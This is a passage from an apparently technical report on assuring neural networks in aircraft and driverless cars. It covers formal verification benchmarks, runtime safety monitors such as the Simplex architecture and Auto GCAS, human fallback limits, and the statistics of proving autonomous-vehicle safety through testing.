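The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers stored its decisions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five instructions, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system follows the one with the lowest score.

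Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still fail in an encounter that falls between the simulated ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced a verifier for these networks that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear equations and inequalities. The verifier temporarily lets a ReLU's output be inconsistent with its input, corrects these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after several corrections have failed. In the worst case, 300 ReLUs would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In practice, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve the rest.

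The table shows seven of the ten properties that they checked.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the "clear" score stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| In the same situation, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the output is never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
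| If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly, the output is never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 3 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the output is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the output is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| If they are far apart in height and the last output was "weak left", the next is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

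Across all ten properties, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of computing, not including five attempts that timed out. Thirty-five of the counterexamples were to the second property, which was itself at fault. Katz and colleagues decided that the behaviour in these cases was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous instruction. The other counterexample confirmed an error that had also appeared in simulations, which Katz and colleagues planned to correct by retraining the network.

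Verifiers have since become much faster. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the 116-second limit per problem. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property in the table. PyRAT, a French tool, proved it in under three seconds for each of the 45 networks, though it used a modern graphics processor.

### Results of the 2026 competition

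VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which research teams run their verifiers on the same problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. The contest grew to eleven teams and 24 main sets in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results for six of the sets.

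| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Problems | Proved | Counter-examples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 348 seconds | 62 | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
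| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1,200 seconds | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The overall figure of 94% depends on which problems the organisers included. Nearly a third of the problems concern two text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN solved all of these problems, and without them its share falls to 91%.

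Verification time generally grows with the size of the network, but the size of the input set can matter more. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel of an image to change, which helps to explain how a verifier could handle 138 million parameters. For one starting point on an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues found that proving the instruction stayed the same took six seconds when each input could change by 0.01, and four hours when it could change by 0.1.

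The type of network also affects how hard its properties are to prove. Vision transformers process images using the same kind of architecture as large language models, which is harder to bound than a network made only of ReLUs. The competition's versions have only two or three layers, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved. The traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 so that they can run on cheap hardware. The most accurate of them classifies 96% of German signs correctly, but no tool proved any property of these networks.

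Several sets of problems come from aviation or driving. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, as a realistic example of future avionics. One property is that a limited error in the sensor readings changes the estimate by only a limited amount. Another set uses a reduced version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, on 52-by-52-pixel images. The property is that at least one predicted box still identifies the object when the pixels change slightly, and α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 problems. These results are evidence that the tools can handle such networks, but they do not mean that a regulator has accepted the proofs.

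### Errors in verifiers

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate gave 955 because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using Anthropic's Claude, came second and gave none.

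The competition's organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to detect. They usually penalise a tool for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner proved 123. The designers of the problems had removed images for which a standard attack could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

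Rounding also causes difficulty, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers store numbers with limited precision. Fifty of the competition's problems concern adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 of them and two other tools reported counterexamples for 17, so they must have disagreed about at least one. The rules allow this when a counterexample breaks the limit only within a tolerance of 0.0001, which could be a rounding error. For a real car, engineers could avoid such disagreements by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

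Another solution is to verify the program that will actually run, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of code, ranging from single functions to whole networks, for testing tools that do this. The correct answer for each piece is known in advance.

### What the properties leave out

A verifier needs a mathematical description of X and Y, but nobody can write one for "every image that contains a pedestrian". Researchers therefore usually start with one image that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to it do not alter the network's answer, a property called local robustness. Interest in this property grew after Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to see could make accurate networks fail, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025).

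A locally robust network can still be wrong. A detector that misses a child in one image could also provably miss her in every slightly different image. A proof about one image also does not apply to the next one the camera records. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, but a car travelling at 13.4 m/s moves 45 centimetres between images if its camera takes 30 a second.

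Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but such networks are often less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. One network, trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 in every pixel, classified 84% of images correctly and was provably robust on 66%. A network of the same design, trained to tolerate 8 steps, classified 57% correctly and was provably robust on 35%. A car maker would have to decide whether a guarantee covering larger changes is worth many more errors on unaltered images.

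A partial solution is to describe the scene and use a second network to generate the image. For one set of problems, researchers joined an image generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The inputs to the combined network are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings, so the property can refer to positions instead of pixels. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. But these proofs cover only images the generator can produce, and a real camera will also record other things, such as glare or a person on the taxiway.

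Even a correct proof about a network does not show that the vehicle is safe. For example, one property proved for ACAS Xu is that the output is never "clear" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. At those speeds the two would meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the aircraft's heading by 3 degrees per second, which in that time would move it about 7 metres sideways, so the warning may come too late to prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that following the network's instructions avoids collisions.

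### Fairness as a property to prove

Verifiers can check a version of individual fairness in which two people who differ only in a protected trait must get the same decision. The verifier analyses two copies of the network together, giving both the same inputs except for the trait, and searches for a case in which their decisions differ. Katz and colleagues also used two copies to check robustness for all inputs at once, but succeeded only on small networks because the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs.

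Suppose a system refers patients when 2x + 0.1g is at least 1, where x is a symptom score between 0 and 1, and g is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. At x = 0.48, the totals are 0.96 and 1.06, so the system refers only the patient from the second group. This counterexample disproves fairness, but it doesn't show that the system treats the groups differently only when x is between 0.45 and 0.5. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) criticises existing verifiers for this limitation. Fairify, for example, either certifies a network or returns a counterexample, without indicating which counterexamples matter most.

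Researchers have proved this kind of fairness for some networks. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) used Fairify to show that its networks were fair over their entire input space before training, then trained them with a method meant to keep them fair. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, which finds unfair pairs by following the possible paths through a network. PyFair can prove that no such pairs exist if it covers every path, but large networks have too many paths for this to work.

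The property is weak, because a network that never receives the protected trait satisfies it automatically. COMPAS, which does not use a defendant's race, would pass despite its unequal false-alarm rates. A network that relied on postcode instead of the trait would also pass.

Group fairness compares rates across populations, so a proof needs to specify how common each input is in each group. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) divides the input space into regions within which the network's decision is the same. It then calculates how much of each group falls into each region and adds up the results.

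Suppose the ReLU network from the start of this section refers a patient whenever y is above 0.5. If the patients in group A are spread evenly over the square of possible inputs, the network refers those in two corner triangles, each with an area of 1/8, for a total of 25%. If group B differs only in that x₂ is spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, the same calculation gives 12.5%. These rates are exact and require no test patients. But the assumed spread of patients usually comes from data, and if it is wrong, the calculated rates may be wrong too. A proof about equal miss rates would also need to specify which patients are ill.

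Early methods for proving that a neural network is fair handled only tiny networks. According to *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019), one could handle at most three inputs and a single hidden layer of two nodes. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021), Sun, Sun and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee, with a small, stated chance of error. They learn a simpler probabilistic model of the network and use it to decide whether the network is fair.

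None of these methods can prove that a car detects children as reliably as adults. A verifier can change a patient's recorded sex, but no formula turns every image of an adult into an equivalent image of a child. Developers still have to measure the difference in detection rates on real images.

### Where proof is most useful

Supporters of formal proof can accept most of these limits but reply that they apply mainly to networks that interpret images. A small controller has a few inputs with physical meanings, such as speed and distance, so engineers can specify exactly what it must do. They can also combine the controller with equations for the vehicle's motion. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, can use this combination to check whether a car keeps a safe distance over a chosen period.

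The competition provides some evidence for this reply. One set of problems concerns a drone controller with 275 parameters. The property to be proved is that a quantity similar to energy keeps falling, which brings the drone back to a steady state after a disturbance. Two tools solved all 80 problems, proving the property in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. The proofs cover the drone's movement, but they represent it with another small neural network, trained to approximate the physics. Engineers still have to check that approximation against a real drone.

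Small networks used as monitors, to check or restrict a larger system, are also easier to verify. The designers of the competition's text classifiers suggest using verified networks to screen what users type before it reaches a larger language system. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems for these classifiers within 20 seconds each, but in 662 of them it found a counterexample, which means the classifier failed the check.

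Developers have to rely mainly on statistical evidence for the pedestrian detector. They can prove that a separate controller brakes whenever the reported distance to a pedestrian falls below 22 metres, but that proof would not help if the detector never reported the pedestrian.

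## Runtime monitors, fallback behaviour and human supervision

Engineers cannot prove that a large neural network will always act safely, but they can limit the harm it does when it fails. One way is to add a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the system as it runs and takes over or restricts it when it reaches a limit. The monitor can be simple enough for engineers to check by conventional methods even if the network is not.

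### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has four parts:

- An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, drives the vehicle in normal operation.
- A safe controller performs one simple manoeuvre, such as braking hard.
- A monitor predicts where the advanced controller's next command would leave the vehicle, and checks whether the safe controller could still prevent an accident from there.
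- A switch passes the command on if the check succeeds and otherwise gives control to the safe controller.

The check must cover more than whether an accident has happened yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but it cannot avoid doing so. The monitor therefore has to keep the car within a smaller set of recoverable states, from which it can always stop in time. If the car is a distance d from the wall, travels at speed v and can brake at a, its state is recoverable when

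v² ≤ 2ad

Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the car can brake at 6 m/s². The car is 17 metres from the wall and moving at 13.4 m/s when a fault makes the advanced controller accelerate at 2 m/s².

1. One-tenth of a second later, the car would be 15.65 metres away and moving at 13.6 m/s. It would need 15.41 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command.
2. After another tenth of a second of acceleration, the car would be 14.28 metres away and need 15.87 metres. The monitor rejects the command and the safe controller brakes.
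3. The car stops 24 centimetres from the wall.

The monitor allows only commands that lead to a recoverable state, and braking in a recoverable state leads to another one, so the car never enters an unrecoverable one. This proof of safety does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues caution, however, that developers still need some confidence in the network itself.

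The proof depends on the monitor having the right values for distance, speed and braking. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it will hit the wall at about 28 km/h. Designers add a margin for such errors and for the delay before the brakes act, but a large margin makes the car brake unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this trade-off for switching rules that engineers calculate in advance. These rules take little computing time but become overcautious when engineers can establish only part of the recoverable set.

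For complicated vehicles, the monitor can simulate the safe controller's manoeuvre before allowing each command. Nobody then has to prove the safe controller correct in advance, but the simulation requires more computing and becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) used neural networks as the safe controller in a case study of F-16 aircraft flying in groups. The networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks still provably prevented collisions.

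### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), known as F3269, applies this approach to drones. It covers any "complex function" not developed under accepted aviation methods such as DO-178C. The designer surrounds that function with a safety monitor, a switch, at least one recovery function and an input manager that validates sensor data. A person can serve as the complex function or as a recovery function.

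Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the parts surrounding a complex function must meet the assurance level that the function itself would have needed. If an autopilot's failure could be catastrophic, its monitor has to meet the strictest level. The designer still has to do assurance work to that level, but on a smaller and simpler component.

The other rule is that the aircraft needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep it safe in every condition in which the complex function operates. If either is missing in some condition, the designer must add it or forbid operation in that condition. For example, a drone that relies on a parachute has no recovery function below the height at which the parachute can open.

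Monitors can cover control much more easily than perception. A few lines of code can compare a drone's altitude with a limit. But a monitor can only catch a pedestrian detector's misses if it has another way to find pedestrians. It could use lidar to detect any solid object in the car's path, which is simpler than recognising a person, but it would also react to harmless objects such as a drifting plastic bag.

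### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot turned his F-16 so tightly over Arizona that he lost consciousness. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

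Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with a human pilot as the advanced controller. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. Before that, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two pilots died this way in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had only begun to install the system. The US Navy is to begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

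These counts come from organisations that built or use the system, but each save is a specific event with flight data, and the Air Force has released cockpit video of the 2016 recovery. The counts leave out crashes that the system did not prevent, so they cannot show how often it fails. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, says the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 crashes.

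The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions last of three priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should start its manoeuvre only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to save the aircraft.

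Avoiding false activations requires each check to be extremely reliable. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm on each check would produce one about every 28 hours. A monitor can also cause a crash. If the navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers prevented it from activating when a system it relies on has failed.

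Much of this success would be hard to repeat in a driverless car. Auto GCAS can rely on a map because the ground does not move, and its data are unaffected if the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. A map cannot show a car where pedestrians are, and the car's monitor often has to use the same sensors as the software it checks.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) propose guards for a system's environment and internal health as well as its behaviour. A guard for the environment may include an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how much each input differs from the training data. The score might be based on the network's confidence, or on how much its internal calculations for an image differ from those for the training images.

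*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses road signs to show what a novelty detector can and cannot find. For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may include too few examples of it. A third sign may appear often in the training data, but the network may have failed to learn it. A novelty detector has a reasonable chance of flagging the first two signs, but it will probably give the third a low novelty score because that sign is familiar.

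Researchers usually test these detectors on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. One common measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Another measure is the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images.

A detector that does well on a balanced test can still be wrong in nearly all its alarms on the road. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, out of 100,000 images it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 9,990, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be correct.

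A correct alarm does not mean that the car is in danger. A bus with a new advertisement is unfamiliar but harmless if the network still recognises it as a large vehicle. The network may also miss a child in a dark coat, even if hundreds of training images have made such a sight familiar. If 30% of missed pedestrians appear in unfamiliar images and 70% in familiar ones, the detector described above will flag only about 36% of the misses (0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 10%). To support a safety claim, testers should measure how many dangerous errors the detector catches, and how early, as well as how well it recognises novelty.

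### When the system and its monitor fail together

Suppose a car's main system issues an unsafe command once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses one unsafe command in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an unsafe command gets through once in 10,000 × 1,000 hours, or 10 million hours. But some causes, such as glare on a camera that both use, can make the main system fail and blind the monitor at the same time. If r is the rate of unsafe commands, m is the monitor's miss rate for other causes and c is the share of unsafe commands with a shared cause, the rate at which unsafe commands get through is

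r × [c + (1 − c) × m]

The table applies this formula to a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year.

| Unsafe commands with a shared cause | Average time between commands that get through | Number per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million hours | 3 |
| 0.1% | 5 million hours | 6 |
| 1% | 910,000 hours | 33 |
| 5% | 196,000 hours | 153 |

A shared cause in only 5% of cases makes the result about 50 times worse. Improving the monitor so that it missed only one in a million of the other unsafe commands would raise the average time only from 196,000 hours to 200,000. The developer has to reduce the shared causes, for instance by giving the monitor its own sensor, power supply and processor.

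Using separate development teams does not guarantee independent failures either. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students had written separately from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs were difficult for all the students. Neural networks can also fail on the same difficult inputs, especially if developers train them on the same images.

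### People as the fallback

Many systems rely on a person to take over when the machine fails, but people are bad at watching for rare events. In the Tempe crash, the operator was looking at her phone. In a 1948 study by Norman Mackworth, observers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported each double jump. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. If a car needed help once in 10,000 hours, a full-time safety operator would have to intervene about once every five years.

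People also lose skills they rarely use. A US aviation safety committee has warned that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills contribute to fatal crashes into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*).

Even a driver who responds to an alarm needs time to take back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a driving simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so when there was no emergency. In a review of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that people took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking the wheel.

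These delays reduce the range of situations from which the car can recover. At 13.4 m/s, a car that brakes automatically after half a second needs about 22 metres to stop. If it waits for a driver who takes 1.9 seconds to respond, it needs about 40 metres, and if the driver takes 25.7 seconds, it needs about 360. A human can therefore be an adequate fallback for a problem the car detects far in advance, such as the end of its operational design domain, but not for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

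Warnings fail for similar reasons. An International Air Transport Association study of 51 accidents and incidents found that pilots did not respond adequately to a terrain warning in 47% of them. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by acting without waiting for the pilot.

### What remote assistance can do

Driverless taxi companies employ people who help their cars remotely. Waymo, which operates in several US cities, says that its remote staff answer the cars' questions and suggest routes while the car's software keeps driving. Staff can tell a stationary car whether it may go around a delivery van, because the car can wait for the answer, but they can't prevent a collision one second away, because they first have to receive the images and understand the scene. They can also create a hazard by answering wrongly, for example by telling a car that it may pass a stopped school bus.

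A single event can also make many cars request remote assistance at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars were designed to treat these junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation first. According to Waymo, so many requests arrived at once that responses were delayed, which left cars standing in junctions and added to the congestion. A company that staffs for the average number of requests can therefore have too few people to respond during such an event.

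### When stopping is dangerous

A car that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, the safest stable state available to it. This often means stopping at the roadside, but a car stopped on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway is still in danger. In Simplex architecture terms, a stopped car is in a recoverable state only if it can safely stay where it is. The monitor therefore has to consider both whether the car can stop and whether it would be safe in the place where it stopped.

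Moving to a safer place can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but here the taxi should have stayed where it was.

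Aircraft cannot stop in the air, so their fallback behaviour has to last longer. Hobbs and colleagues give circling as an example of a safe state for a fixed-wing aircraft. Garmin's Autoland lands the aircraft. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes its first use in a real emergency, when a twin-engine aircraft lost cabin pressure and the system landed it near Denver. Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they let the system finish the flight because of icing, cloud and mountains.

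### Whether a monitor inherits disparities

A monitor that uses the same camera as the main system can perform poorly on the same groups of people. All eight pedestrian detectors in Li and colleagues' study missed children more often than adults, so if one camera-based detector were used to check another, both would probably miss many of the same children.

The effect depends on how often the monitor catches people the main detector misses. The table uses the earlier hypothetical detector, which misses 2% of adults and 5% of children, with invented figures for two monitors. The first monitor uses lidar and fails to catch 10% of the missed people in each group. The second uses the same camera as the detector and fails to catch 60% of the missed adults and 80% of the missed children.

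| Version | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 2% | 5% | 3 points | 2.5 |
| Lidar monitor | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3 points | 2.5 |
| Same-camera monitor | 1.2% | 4% | 2.8 points | 3.3 |

Both monitors make adults and children safer, but the same-camera monitor helps adults more, so the ratio of a child's risk to an adult's rises from two and a half to more than three. The lidar monitor leaves this ratio unchanged because it works equally well for both groups, though a real lidar may not. To find the combined miss rates, auditors have to test the detector and the monitor on the same people, rather than separately, and count the people in each group whom both miss.

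## How much testing is enough

Monitors and fallback behaviour should make accidents rarer, but engineers cannot calculate from a design how often the finished car will kill someone, so they have to measure the rate by driving it. Human drivers kill someone so rarely per mile that an autonomous car can go a very long way without a death and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

### No deaths in n miles

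Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true rate is λ deaths per mile and every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of such a record is (1 − λ)ⁿ. When λ is small, this is almost exactly e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a system drives a million miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence limit on its death rate is 3 per million miles. That is 275 times the rate for human drivers in the US.

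In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even a fleet five times safer than human drivers has only a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the distance needed to support the same limit rises to 435 million miles, and after two, to 578 million.

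Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate accurately, or to show that it is modestly safer than human drivers. A count of x deaths typically varies by about √x through chance, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
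|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers really is safer, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million |

Injuries need far fewer miles because they are about 70 times as common as deaths.

On a safety engineers' mailing list, the software researcher Derek Jones called the assumption of 100 cars silly. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before anyone permits mass operation. The driving record of 100,000 cars can show that they have been safe, but only after the public has been exposed to the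 risk.

Some researchers think the public should bear the risk of releasing autonomous cars early. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) argues that early release improves the technology faster and could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. That argument depends on a forecast of how quickly the cars will improve, and today's road users would have to accept a risk for the benefit of later ones.

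### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation has had this problem for longer and in a more extreme form. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

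Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures from tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the testers had run the software for 22 times as long as its estimated average time between failures at that point. After 130, the ratio was about 70. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the software less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the testers need another long run without failures to restore their confidence.

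### Counting what engineers already know

The rule of three takes account only of a car's mileage. A Bayesian analysis starts with the engineers' confidence in the car's safety before road testing and updates it as the miles accumulate. But engineers can choose an optimistic starting point without realising it, and with few or no deaths in the data, that choice largely determines the result.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, limit this danger by asking for a single belief and assuming the worst about everything else. Suppose engineers are 90% confident, from checking the monitors and from simulation, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The method puts the remaining 10% on a car only just worse than human drivers, which is the kind of bad car that is hardest to expose. After n miles without a death, the confidence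 that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is approximately

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−pn))

where p is the human death rate. This reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence, they need 476 million.

In the first case, the 69 million miles raise confidence only from 90% to 95%. The initial 90% came from work done before the car reached the road, and anyone who doubts that work has no reason to accept the result. A death also sharply raises the mileage required, because a nearly perfect car would almost never kill anyone. Starting from 90% confidence, a fleet would need about 190 million miles with no deaths to support a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, but 3.9 billion miles if there were one death.

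Zhao and colleagues also analysed how much testing a car needs after its software changes. If a car has completed its 69 million miles and engineers are 99% sure that a new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

### The largest record so far

Waymo publishes its crash rates on its *Safety Impact* page. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. They had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.82%.

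The counts follow from these two figures. If b is the number of crashes expected of human drivers, then 0.9482b = 55, so b is 58 and Waymo had 3. The percentages for individual cities imply that two of the three crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

With three events, the 95% interval for the long-run average is 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%. The table applies the same calculation to other outcomes, treating the human figure as exact.

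| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury when one vehicle ran into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

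Chance cannot explain these differences. Waymo would need to have had about 40 more serious crashes for chance to be a plausible explanation. It is harder to determine whether the expected numbers are right.

### Where the human figures come from

Waymo takes its human benchmark from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, and makes several adjustments. One is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, so a collision between two human-driven cars adds two to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo and a human-driven car adds one to Waymo's. Counting crashes on the human side would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high relative to the human rate.

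People do not report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo must tell NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, about every crash in which someone alleges an injury. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the estimated reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not apply the correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against its cars.

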